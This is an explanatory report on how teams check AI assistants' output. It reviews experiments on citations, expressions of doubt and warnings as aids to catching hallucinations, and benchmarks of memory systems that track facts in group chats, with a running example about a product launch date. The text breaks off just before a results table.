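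Feigh describes three problems with checking an assistant's work. Checking takes mental effort because people don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or when they have looked hard enough. It takes time, since a person who finds an error has to correct it and check again. It is also discouraging, because a successful check often finds nothing wrong. People become less vigilant when a system is usually right, so a more accurate assistant may make each remaining error harder to catch.

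Evidence on whether checking cancels the benefit of AI varies with the type of work. Taipei Times (2026) contrasts two experiments. In customer support, where tasks were standard and answers easy to evaluate, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14%. Experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19% longer with AI, largely because they spent time writing requests, waiting, reviewing and correcting. The second result is from early 2025, and models have become far better at programming since then, so the 19% is no guide to current tools. The contrast between answers that are easy to check and those that are hard to check is more likely to last.

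More recent surveys and interviews suggest that the work has changed but don't establish whether there is more of it. In *The Illusion of Relief*, Dasanayake, Mandić and colleagues (2026) analysed questionnaires from 44 software practitioners in nine organisations. The practitioners reported saving time, but also spending effort on supplying context and on reviewing and correcting the output. The researchers could not determine whether total mental workload had risen or fallen. One participant in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) was sure they worked harder with AI, and said they read every line because "I'm accountable for it".

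Such a person could save time by checking only the doubtful parts, if the assistant marked them. *The Checking Problem* (2026) estimates how much of a tool's output a reviewer must read to keep errors within a set limit. When the tool did not indicate its confidence, the reviewer had to read everything. Requiring the tool to cite its sources and state its confidence reduced the share to 49%. When the tool also checked its own work, the share fell to 44%, but the tool took 2.3 times as long and the errors exceeded the limit.

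How much the assistant helps a team also depends on whether people know what their colleagues have checked. Suppose the assistant's answer saves Luis ten minutes and takes two minutes to check. If Luis checks it and says so in the thread, the team saves eight minutes. If all four check it separately, the team saves only two. If each assumes that somebody else has checked, the team appears to save ten minutes, but nobody knows whether the date is right.

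People often leave the checking to whoever receives the work. *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports a global study in which 66% of employees who use AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it. They may not do so routinely, but it can leave others to find and correct the errors. The consulting firm Deloitte Australia, for example, apologised for a A$440,000 government report that contained several AI-generated errors.

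"Workslop" is AI output that looks finished but that someone else has to fix. According to Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI*, one study found that 40% of workslop passed between colleagues of the same rank and 18% went from staff to their managers. The conceptual paper *AI Debt* compares unchecked work to a debt that someone other than the borrower often has to repay. A survey that asks only Luis how much time the assistant saved him will miss the time Aisha spent correcting its answer.

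### What have workplace trials recorded?

Governments have run some of the largest trials of AI assistants at work, mostly with Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works in programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The UK government gave licences to 20,000 employees for three months in late 2024 (*Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 2025).

The UK Department for Business and Trade published its own evaluation of 1,000 Microsoft 365 Copilot licences, about 70% of which went to volunteers and the rest to randomly selected staff. Thomas and Woolgar (2025) write in *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* that the evaluation aimed to find out, among other things, how staff used Copilot, whether it saved them time and how satisfied they were. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK* reports that the evaluators used staff diaries, interviews and observed exercises, and that 72% of users were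 satisfied or very satisfied. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that about 300 participants agreed to let the department analyse their data, and that the accuracy of Copilot's output varied considerably between tasks.

The Australian government ran a six-month trial of Microsoft Copilot in 56 agencies, with nearly 6,000 licences. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings* show that 86% of participants wanted to keep Copilot, though only a third used it daily. More than 2,000 people gave feedback, but The Decoder's *Australian government pilots Microsoft Copilot with mixed results* notes that some questions received only hundreds of responses.

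The headline results of these trials do not include separate rates for false statements, lost context and deflected blame. Satisfaction is a poor substitute for these rates, because a user can like a summary without noticing that it contains an old date. Diaries and interviews can record only the errors that somebody noticed. If staff check less carefully, they will report fewer errors, and the assistant will look more reliable than it is. Observed exercises avoid this problem when the observers know the right answers.

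The trials also mainly cover employees using Copilot for their own work, so they can't show how an error spreads through a shared channel. To measure that, researchers would need to check a sample of the assistant's posts, including ones nobody had questioned, against the thread and the files, and with the people concerned. In the launch channel, they would find the invented legal sign-off as well as the date that Aisha corrected.

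## Do sources, expressions of doubt and warnings help people catch false statements?

When the assistant told Luis that the launch was on 3 June and that legal had signed off, it gave him nothing to judge the answer by. A designer could add links to the messages behind an answer, wording that expresses doubt, highlights on uncertain passages, a second answer for comparison, or a general warning that the assistant makes mistakes. In experiments, some of these designs helped people catch errors, but people still missed many with every design.

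In all four of the main experiments below, each participant judged the answers alone. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of how people deal with AI errors and listed none as a group task. Group tests may exist elsewhere, but these results don't show what happens when several colleagues read the same answer.

### What counts as success

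Appropriate reliance means accepting an assistant's correct answers and rejecting its wrong ones. Making people more suspicious is not enough, because they may also reject correct answers. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 correct and 20 wrong. The table compares three invented readers.

| Reader | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Good decisions (of 100) |
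|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects half at random | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Checks well | 76 | 14 | 90 |

The second reader trusts the assistant less than the first and avoids ten errors, but also rejects 40 right answers. In an experiment that counted only accepted errors, this would look like an improvement. Luis could still look up the date after rejecting a right answer, but then the assistant would have saved him no time.

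*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measures appropriate reliance by dividing the rate at which people accept right answers by the rate at which they accept wrong ones. The first two readers both score 1 because they treat right and wrong answers alike. The third accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a ratio of about 3.2. But a reader who accepts 10% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones scores 5 and gets almost no use out of the assistant, so the two rates matter as well.

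### Wording that expresses doubt

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any other source. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search assistant that was right on four questions and wrong on four. One of these three groups saw answers that expressed no doubt. In the other two, half the answers opened with doubt, worded in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

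| Group | Correct final answers | Agreed with the assistant | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 63.9% | 80.9% | 2.13 |
| First-person doubt | 72.8% | 74.8% | 2.10 |
| Impersonal doubt | 67.9% | 77.6% | 2.03 |
| No AI | 74.2% | – | 1.57 |

When the assistant expressed doubt in the first person, people's accuracy rose by almost nine points and they took no more time overall. When it expressed doubt impersonally, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. People without AI did best and finished fastest, but the assistant was wrong half the time, so this comparison is a poor test of whether to use one at all.

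The assistant expressed doubt at random, about right answers as well as wrong ones, so its doubt could prompt people to check an answer but couldn't help them identify which answers were wrong. Among people who saw doubt expressed in the first person, 34% of their answers to the items with doubt drew on their own internet search, compared with 23% for the other items. First-person doubt raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the assistant was wrong, but lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when the assistant was right.

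On these figures, random doubt improves people's accuracy overall only if more than about 26% of the assistant's answers are wrong (3.0 ÷ (3.0 + 8.4) = 0.26). If the assistant is right nine times out of ten, random doubt would lower people's accuracy by about two points. This assumes that people would react the same way to a better assistant, which they might not.

Doubt about some answers also seems to have made people warier of the rest. When the assistant gave a wrong answer without expressing doubt, the first-person group was right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the group that never saw any doubt. The first-person group was also less willing to use the assistant in future. A company might see that as a drawback, but it was a sensible response to an assistant this inaccurate.

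Expressions of doubt would be much more useful if they appeared mainly on wrong answers. That requires good calibration, which means that about 80% of the answers an assistant gives with 80% confidence are right. Older research cited by Kim and colleagues found that models were often overconfident, and the models that Kalai and colleagues tested more recently were still too ready to answer. An assistant with this tendency will often sound sure when it should sound doubtful.

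Small changes in wording can strongly affect whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% for "I'm quite sure it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so the exact order of similar phrases means little. But a model that chooses between "fairly" and "quite" for style could still change what a team does.

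### Labels and percentages

A product can also show confidence outside the text, as a label or a percentage. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers were badly wrong. One recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another multiplied force by mass to get acceleration.

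Among people who saw some sign of confidence, answers marked as high-confidence scored 3.77 out of 5 for perceived accuracy and answers marked as low-confidence scored 3.62. Right answers also scored 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the marking affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and neither had much effect. People rated one screenshot without having to act on it, so the experiment measured their impressions of the answers rather than how much they would rely on them.

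Interviews with eight users suggest that confidence scores may mislead partly because people interpret them differently. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so "I wouldn't need to do that". If Luis reads "85% confident" this way, the label will make him less likely to open the thread.

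Warren and colleagues suggest erring towards low confidence, because people lost more trust after a confident error than after a correct answer expressed with doubt. That protects the product's reputation, but the medical experiment showed that needless doubt can also lead people to reject right answers. Microsoft's design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends first-person doubt and warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, so designers should test them with their own users.

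### Links to sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and sources separately. Its 308 participants answered obscure factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An invented model called Theta also answered each question and was wrong half the time. Participants saw Theta's answer alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. The table shows how often people's final answers were correct and how long they spent on questions that Theta got wrong.

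| What people saw | Correct when Theta was right | Correct when Theta was wrong | Minutes when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 1.05 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 1.39 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 1.44 |

An explanation made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources without an explanation made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, though they took about half a minute longer when Theta was wrong. That extra time is small for one question but adds up over a day of questions.

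Sources alone were best for catching errors, but not necessarily best overall. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, these figures imply that people would reach the correct answer 74% of the time with both an explanation and sources, and 69% of the time with sources alone. Sources alone would do better only if more than about 43% of the assistant's answers were wrong. A team might still prefer them for questions where a missed error is much worse than a needless check, such as whether the lawyers have approved something.

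Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one in every task that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the answer right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them. Part of this difference may reflect who chose to click. Even people who opened a source usually got the answer wrong in these cases, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

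Later studies support the benefit of sources but find that people seldom use them. In experiments with a chatbot for data analysis, *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) found that citations tended to make correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less so. For incorrect claims, citations worked better than showing the program code, presumably because a small window with the steps and results was easier to follow. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) recorded how people used references in several chatbots. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering over a reference and 12% for clicking on one. Users were still satisfied with the answers.

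People check more when an experiment provides checking tools. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one. But some checked with the same chatbot that had given them the answer, and participants agreed more often with a warm chatbot when it was wrong. Click counts alone would not have shown this agreement, because a person can open a checking tool and still agree with the chatbot.

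These findings are a reason to put the evidence where people will see it without clicking. People interviewed by Warren and colleagues preferred excerpts from the source to bare links, partly because excerpts were quicker to check. In the launch thread, the assistant could quote Maya's message under the date, so that Luis would see who wrote it and when.

### When a citation is wrong or out of date

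A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, has nothing to do with the question, or discusses the right subject without supporting the sentence. Published error rates often cover only one of these failures. For example, a team can't use the rates of invented citations that Naboulsi measured to estimate how often a working link in a search assistant leads to a page that supports the sentence beside it.

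Citation accuracy also varies between products. When Kim and colleagues collected sources from the search assistant Perplexity in summer 2024, every source they examined was real and relevant. They note that an earlier evaluation of popular AI search engines often found inaccurate sources and unsupported statements. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* found that the Chinese model Qwen gave less accurate references than some other chatbots, yet users still tended to accept its answers without opening the references. A team therefore can't assume that a product's citations are good just because nobody complains about them.

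Poor citations may be worse than none. Some participants in the Theta experiment wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. Readers who react this way and don't open the links will trust an answer with a broken or irrelevant link more than the same answer without one.

In a team's own messages, a citation can be accurate and still mislead, because a correction may appear later in the thread. A link to Maya's first message would support the 3 June date, so it would help Luis only if it also showed her later message or he read further down. This problem arises less often with public facts, such as Brazil's population, because a web page that states one doesn't usually have a separate correction. The experiments on sources used questions with stable answers, so a single link would probably help less with a team's changing plans than those experiments suggest.

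### Highlighting uncertain passages

Highlighting should let people check a few words instead of a whole answer. Bo and colleagues tested it with 400 people on reasoning problems from the American law-school entrance test and on estimating the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in photographs of jars. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. This order shows more clearly than the experiments by Kim and colleagues whether the advice changed anyone's mind.

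The highlighting turned a word red if the model had given it a probability below about 37%, and pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. On the reasoning problems, highlighting made people better at resisting bad advice. They also seemed to follow good advice less often, though that could have been chance. On the jars, they became less willing to adopt a good estimate outright. Of the three designs in the experiment, highlighting had the least effect on reliance, and it worsened people's opinions of the advice.

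One weakness is that a word's probability doesn't measure whether the statement is true. A model may give similar probabilities to "launch" and "release" when either would do, which would put a harmless word in red. It may also copy "3 June" from Maya's first message with near certainty. Luis would then see the date without any colour and might assume the system had checked it.

Other rules for choosing the highlights may work better. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study in which highlighting code that programmers were likely to edit helped them finish faster. In another, answers were easier to check when the highlighting was based on how factual each part was. A third found the familiar trade-off, in which people accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones. A team assistant's harness could mark any sentence for which it found no supporting message. That would flag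 the legal sign-off and give Luis a specific question to ask, but it would miss 3 June, which has a supporting message.

### Answers that disagree

People can also spot an error when an answer contradicts itself. In the Theta experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans lived in Brazil, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had inconsistent explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

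This comparison is less reliable than the one for sources, because Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random. They occurred naturally in explanations for three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons. About seven in ten people still accepted an answer that its own figures disproved. People evidently need contradictions pointed out to them, and the researchers suggest that software could detect and highlight them.

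A product could give people more chances to catch false statements by asking the model the same question several times and showing where the answers differ. Kalai and colleagues used a similar comparison to decide when a model should abstain, but showing the differing answers would leave that decision to the reader. If one answer gave 3 June and another gave 10 June, Luis would know to check the thread, though he couldn't tell from the answers which date was right.

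Kim and colleagues point to earlier findings that disagreement between several responses can make people less likely to accept errors. Their own experiment did not test this, because it included contradictions only within single answers. Showing several responses would take extra computing and reading time, and people would have to learn that two differently worded answers may mean the same thing.

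Agreement between answers could mislead people more than disagreement helps them. If every answer comes from the same model reading the same incomplete thread, they may all give the same wrong date, 3 June, and the repetition would look like confirmation. This is a realistic risk because participants in *The Decision to Verify* named agreement between sources as their main reason for accepting information. A second answer is better evidence if it comes from a fresh search of the whole channel or from a colleague who was there when the date changed.

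### General warnings

The easiest measure to add is a standing warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes." Because it applies equally to every answer, it doesn't show people which answers are wrong. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that such warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one study they describe, a standard ChatGPT warning did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. In another, measures that focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by particular false claims.

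The experiment by Bo and colleagues is a partial exception. They followed every piece of advice with a short reminder to verify the information. On the reasoning problems, this was the only design that significantly improved appropriate reliance, because people followed more of the good advice and less of the bad. The reminder did not have the same benefit in the jar task.

None of the designs significantly changed the share of correct final answers on the reasoning problems either. Across all groups, people got 36.0% right alone and 46.1% after advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the assistant's. Each person saw only four pieces of advice, so they had little time to get used to the reminder. The researchers warn that people may learn to ignore it.

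In *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 526 students and staff at a German university, 116 of whom regularly used both ChatGPT and the university's own chatbot. The university's chatbot carried the university's logo and colours and showed a warning about false information only on the login page, while ChatGPT always showed one below the message box. Both used GPT-4o by default.

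Users reported noticing fewer hallucinations in the university's chatbot than in ChatGPT, with average scores of 3.23 and 3.85 out of 5. But when the researchers asked each chatbot 50 questions, the university's chatbot gave 25 false answers and ChatGPT gave 19. Users may have trusted the familiar logo, or noticed fewer errors because nothing reminded them to look for them.

The survey can't separate these explanations. People also used the two chatbots for different things: they used the university's mainly for study and work, and ChatGPT for private purposes too. A difference of six answers out of 50 could easily be chance, so the safer conclusion is that the university's chatbot was no more accurate than ChatGPT, not that it was less accurate. Users said they were about equally careful with both, although their answers to the questions measuring care were not very consistent with one another.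 Hannig and colleagues recommend a warning inside the chat, citing an earlier study in which warnings helped people detect hallucinations without making them doubt true statements.

A warning can be more useful if it describes where a system tends to fail. Blanchard and colleagues report that such descriptions helped people check the system's output and rely on it appropriately in three kinds of task. In the launch channel, the assistant could say that it had received only the first 50 messages of the thread. Luis would then know that the date might have changed later, which a general warning that AI makes mistakes would not tell him.

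### How people say they detect errors

People may need help catching false statements because many judge an answer by whether it seems right. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 computer engineering students how they identify hallucinations. Of the 96 useful comments, 46% described some form of checking. The rest described judging by feel, most often that an answer was illogical, inconsistent or unexpected. Some students were suspicious of answers that were too long, too general or without sources.

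Intuition can catch nonsense, but it doesn't help someone choose between 3 June and 10 June when both dates look reasonable. Among the comments about checking, 70% described using something other than the model, such as lecture slides, a book or a test run of the code. The other 30% described going back to the same model, by asking again or requesting a source or a confidence level. Asking again can expose a guess, but if the model is given the same outdated message, it will probably repeat the outdated date. Displays of several answers have the same limitation.

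These comments came from one group of technically trained students and describe what they remember doing. A larger survey by Warren and colleagues also found that people check irregularly. Of 1,000 American AI users, about 95% said they verified answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did. Looking for more information online and reviewing the chatbot's sources were among the most common methods. Asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots were the least common, so designs that automatically show a chatbot's confidence or compare answers from several chatbots would give people information that most don't seek out.

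In the same survey, 52% said they checked answers for accuracy before sharing them. People can do this in a private chat because only they see the answer at first. A team assistant posts its answer to everyone at once, so no one can check it before the rest of the team sees it.

### When several people can object

The Theta results also give a rough estimate of how much sources might help when several people read the same answer. Suppose four people judge a wrong answer independently, with the same success rates as the participants. The chance that at least one of them judges it correctly is 63% when they see only the answer and 78% when they also see sources.

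But people also reject right answers. When they see only the answer, the chance that at least one of the four would reject a right answer is 80%, so objections would be more common when the assistant was right than when it was wrong. With sources, that chance falls to 71%, and objections become slightly more common when the assistant is wrong. The figures are extreme because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, whereas colleagues often know their own plans. The figures also depend on the four people judging independently, which real colleagues rarely do.

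Even so, the calculation suggests that sources could help a team by making it easier to tell a good objection from a bad one, a benefit that tests of single readers don't measure. When Aisha wrote only that the date was wrong, Luis had her word against the assistant's. If she had linked to Maya's message about 10 June, he could have settled the matter by reading one line.

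## Can memory systems follow a conversation with many speakers?

Before a team assistant can quote Maya's message about 10 June, it has to find the new date among the old messages or in its stored memory. Developers designed most memory systems for conversations between one person and one assistant. Unlike in a team channel, almost every stored fact in those conversations concerns the user, and a newer statement usually replaces an older one.

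### What a group adds

The right answer can depend on who is asking. If Luis asks what he still has to do, he wants to know about customer support, while Aisha would want to know about marketing. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *GroupMemBench*, express this by making the asker part of the problem:

answer = f(question, asker, memory)

In a private chat the asker never changes, so software can leave that term out.

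People in a group also disagree. If Tom thinks the launch is rushed and Aisha thinks it is late, a memory system should keep both opinions. If Maya says the launch is on 3 June and later says 10 June, the system should mark the first date as superseded. To tell these cases apart, it needs to record who made each statement and whether it was an opinion or a decision.

One word can mean different things to people in different roles. Yang and colleagues give the example of "token", which is a piece of text to someone who works on language models and a login credential to someone who designs computer systems. People in different roles may also use different words for the same thing, so a manager's question may share no vocabulary with the engineer's message that answers it.

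People also talk about one another, so *SpeakerMem-R1* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the source of a statement from its owner, the person it concerns. If Tom writes that Luis has agreed to work on launch day, Tom is the source and Luis is the owner. A system that stores only "Luis agreed to work on launch day" loses the source, and Tom's report then looks like a promise from Luis.

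### When the model can read the whole chat

Some of these difficulties remain even without a memory system. *CL-bench Life* (2026), a test by Tencent's Hunyuan team and Fudan University, gives the model all the text it needs for each of 405 tasks. The material includes chats, personal notes and activity logs, which people assembled partly from existing private and public sources. The conversations averaged about 13,000 tokens and none exceeded 35,000, so they fitted easily into a current context window.

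On group chats and meeting transcripts, GPT-5.4 solved 30.4% of the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro 28.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 28.1%. These scores are low partly because an answer had to satisfy every item on a checklist, which averaged 13 items. An answer with an independent 90% chance of satisfying each item would pass a 13-item checklist only about 25% of the time. Across all task types, GPT-5.4 fully solved 19% of the tasks but satisfied at least 60% of the checklist in about 77% of them.

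The most common error in group conversations was confusion about who had authority or responsibility. In one task, Alice had created a Slack channel and written its working rules, but Clara made the final decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook Clara for Alice's subordinate. Models also often attributed statements to the wrong speaker. Less often, they failed to recognise that two names referred to the same person, or used information that someone had later corrected.

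This ranking depends on what the tasks required, so it doesn't show that outdated information is a minor problem in real teams. Confusion about roles can also lead to a wrong date. An assistant that mistook Aisha for the project lead might treat her suggestion of 17 June as a decision.

### How seven systems store and find a fact

When the chat is too long to read in full, the harness needs a way to select from it. The simplest is keyword search. BM25 keeps every message unchanged, with an index of the words in it. When a question arrives, it gives each message a score by adding up this quantity for every word in the question:

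rarity × *f*(*k* + 1) / (*f* + *kL*)

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the message. *L* is greater than 1 for messages that are longer than average, which lowers their scores, and the constant *k* limits the credit for repeating a word. Rare words count for more. Among 30,000 messages, a word that occurs in 30 has about three times the weight of one that occurs in 3,000. The highest-scoring messages go to the language model. BM25 cannot match "launch" with "release".

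Embedding search finds messages similar in meaning to a question. A separate model converts each message into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the question in the same way and returns the messages with the closest embeddings. But "the launch is on 3 June" and "the launch is on 10 June" have very similar embeddings, so similarity gives little basis for ranking the current date first.

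Mem0 uses a language model to extract short facts from new messages. It compares each fact with similar ones already in its store and uses the model to determine whether to add the new fact, update an old one or delete one. To answer a later question, Mem0 searches these facts, not the original messages.

MemGPT divides memory into a small working section inside the context window and a large archive outside it. The model moves text between the two with software tools, much as a computer moves data between memory and disk. To answer a question about an old decision, it searches the archive and brings the relevant passages into the window.

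In A-Mem, a language model turns new material into notes and links related notes. A search can then find one note and follow its links to others. For example, a search that finds Maya's change of date might also reach Tom's note about the payment tests, which gives the reason for the change.

HippoRAG uses a language model to pick out people, things and the relations between them, and builds a graph that links these to the original passages. For a question about the payment tests, the software starts at the payment tests in the graph, spreads a score outwards along the connections, and returns the passages with the highest scores. It spreads the score using a variant of PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages.

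Hindsight rewrites messages as memories that state who was involved and when. A reflection step combines and rewrites these memories as more information arrives. Hindsight's search returns the rewritten versions, so the answer depends on what they preserve.

### The launch date in BM25 and Mem0

Suppose Maya first writes "The launch date is 3 June" and later writes "Then we move the launch to 10 June." Luis asks for the launch date.

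BM25 searches both messages in their original wording. The question shares "launch" and "date" with the first message but only "launch" with the second, so the message with the old date probably ranks higher. This does no harm if both messages reach the model, because their timestamps show which came later. But in a channel where hundreds of messages mention the launch, the second one may rank too low to reach the model. If Maya had written only "Then let's say the 10th", her message would share no useful words with the question, and BM25 would miss it.

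Mem0 extracts "The launch is on 3 June" from the first message. When Maya changes the date, Mem0 should find and update that fact. Luis then gets the right answer from one short memory, but the assistant can't tell him that the date changed or why. If the language model adds the new date instead of updating the old one, the store contains both, and the search may return either.

Yang and colleagues blame Mem0's poor results on additions of this kind, which left obsolete statements beside new ones. *SocialMemBench* (Owolabi, 2026), which tests memory in social groups, describes the opposite fault in Mem0 and three other systems, where an update removes the earlier state. Both faults can occur in one system because a language model makes a separate choice for each fact.

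Aisha's suggestion of 17 June could also cause an error. Mem0 could extract the date from her message, but Maya's reply might be just "no". An extractor that reads that reply without enough context may find no fact in it, so the rejected date could stay in the store.

### What GroupMemBench tested

Yang and colleagues, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Microsoft, generated 120,000 workplace messages to test memory systems, with 30,000 each for technology, finance, healthcare and manufacturing. A program first laid out projects, topics, phases and 6 to 18 people per field, and gave each person a role, a level of expertise and a writing style. It then picked an author and a place in the discussion for each message, and GPT-5 wrote the text.

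About two-thirds of the messages were replies within a project, and about a tenth crossed from one project to another. The program also introduced mistakes, typos, disagreements and 352 reversed decisions.

Each question began with a message that contained the answer, unless the correct response was that no answer existed. A language model drafted the question and assigned it to one of the people in the chat. A basic assistant with a search tool then tried to answer. If it succeeded, the language model made the question harder. The question entered the test only when the assistant failed.

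The published percentages imply that the results cover 715 questions.

| Question type | What a system must do | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Several steps | Connect a message to another that refers to it indirectly | 182 |
| Updated fact | Give the current state of a changed decision, its earlier state or what triggered the change | 107 |
| Ambiguous term | Match the asker's wording to another role's wording | 106 |
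| About the asker | Work out who "I" is and what that person said or needs | 49 |
| Time | Combine phrases such as "this Friday" with message dates | 162 |
| No answer | Recognise that the chat does not contain the answer | 109 |

Systems that needed a language model to build memories used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. GPT-5 answered the questions and judged the answers. The researchers checked 100 of its judgments and agreed with 99. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

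| Method | Several steps | Updated fact | Ambiguous term | About the asker | Time | No answer | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 40.1 | 25.2 | 14.2 | 40.8 | 54.9 | 78.0 | 43.2 |
| Embedding search | 36.3 | 23.4 | 21.7 | 46.9 | 32.7 | 75.2 | 38.0 |
| Mem0 | 22.0 | 4.7 | 11.3 | 20.4 | 16.7 | 82.6 | 25.7 |
| MemGPT | 22.5 | 17.8 | 20.8 | 28.6 | 12.4 | 78.0 | 28.2 |
| A-Mem | 35.2 | 22.4 | 26.4 | 46.9 | 23.5 | 67.9 | 35.1 |
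| HippoRAG | 39.6 | 27.1 | 30.2 | 42.9 | 29.6 | 75.2 | 39.7 |
| Hindsight | 42.3 | 17.8 | 37.7 | 40.8 | 54.9 | 77.1 | 46.0 |

Hindsight answered only 20 more of the 715 questions correctly than BM25 did, a gap that could be due to chance. Building Hindsight's memories cost an average of $32 for each set of 30,000 messages, while building BM25's index cost almost nothing. The other four memory systems did worse than BM25. An eighth method, GraphRAG, which can search summaries of related material, came last at 20.6%.

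The overall scores give credit for correct abstentions, so an assistant that answered "I don't know" to everything would score 15%. On answerable questions, Hindsight got 40% right, BM25 37% and Mem0 16%. Mem0 had the highest score in the table on unanswerable questions, 82.6%, but Yang and colleagues attribute this to how little it had stored, not to good judgment about when to decline.

No system scored above 28% on updated facts. HippoRAG got 29 of the 107 right, and Mem0 got five (4.67%). Hindsight did best on ambiguous terms but was well behind BM25 on updates. Yang and colleagues think both results come from combining notes from several messages, which helps connect different people's wording but can also preserve an old decision after the team has changed it.

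But the update score covers three different tasks. A system that kept only 10 June would answer Luis correctly but fail a question about the original date. The published results don't separate questions about the current state from questions about history, so the 28% ceiling doesn't measure how often an assistant would give Luis the wrong date.

### Where the answers were lost

Yang and colleagues traced one question through all the systems. A compliance officer asked who had to agree on the formatting rules for a plan. In an earlier message, the officer had asked for Finance and Data Engineering to agree on them.

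BM25 ranked that message second and embedding search ranked it seventh, and GPT-5 answered correctly with both. Hindsight had rewritten the message but kept the officer, the request and the two departments together, which was also enough for a correct answer. Mem0 returned memories that contained little more than "Phase is Risk: Formatting Inconsistencies". Without the department names, GPT-5 answered "Legal, Risk, and Reporting teams."

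A-Mem returned three posts by a data analyst on the same subject, and GPT-5 gave no answer. HippoRAG and MemGPT also returned other people's messages. GPT-5 merged the departments in them into longer lists, which included the two correct ones and several that the officer had not named. In a real team, such an answer could bring people into a decision that didn't concern them.

Yang and colleagues counted an error as a retrieval failure when the search returned no message with the necessary evidence, and as a reasoning failure when it returned the evidence but GPT-5 answered wrongly. Across the test, retrieval failures occurred on 41% to 79% of the answerable questions and reasoning failures on 7% to 24%.

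The figures support their conclusion that retrieval is the bottleneck better than their claim that models answer reliably once they have the evidence. Suppose a system finds the evidence for 50 questions out of 100 and gets 35 of those right. The 15 wrong answers are 15% of all questions, but 30% of those where the model had the evidence. Ambiguous terms were harder still. With almost every system, GPT-5 was correct less than 40% of the time even when it had the right message.

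"Retrieval failure" also covers two faults that need different fixes. In the formatting example, the returned Mem0 memories had lost the request and the departments, and no search can recover details missing from the stored text. A-Mem's notes still named their authors, but the search favoured a colleague who had posted repeatedly on the subject. Giving priority to the asker's own messages might have fixed that without changing the stored notes.

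### How much depends on the test?

The chats were artificial. GPT-5 rated them as similar to a month of the researchers' real group chats on most measures, but it had also written them. The labels on the messages may have favoured BM25, a keyword search. Every message was labelled with details such as the speaker's role and the project phase, and the compliance officer's question named the phase exactly, which greatly helps a keyword search. The other systems received similar labels, but people in ordinary channels rarely label their messages this consistently or repeat the label when they ask a question.

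Yang and colleagues discarded questions that a basic search assistant could answer, which lowers every score. Hindsight's 46% is therefore a poor measure of how often it would help with everyday requests. The selection probably does not explain why BM25 did well, since removing questions that simple searches handle well should, if anything, have helped the more elaborate systems.

The small model that built the memories is a more serious concern, since a better one might extract better facts. Zheng and colleagues reran part of the test with two newer models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, using each one to build the memories and answer the questions. The table compares the new results with the original ones. Each cell shows the percentage correct on all questions, then on updated facts.

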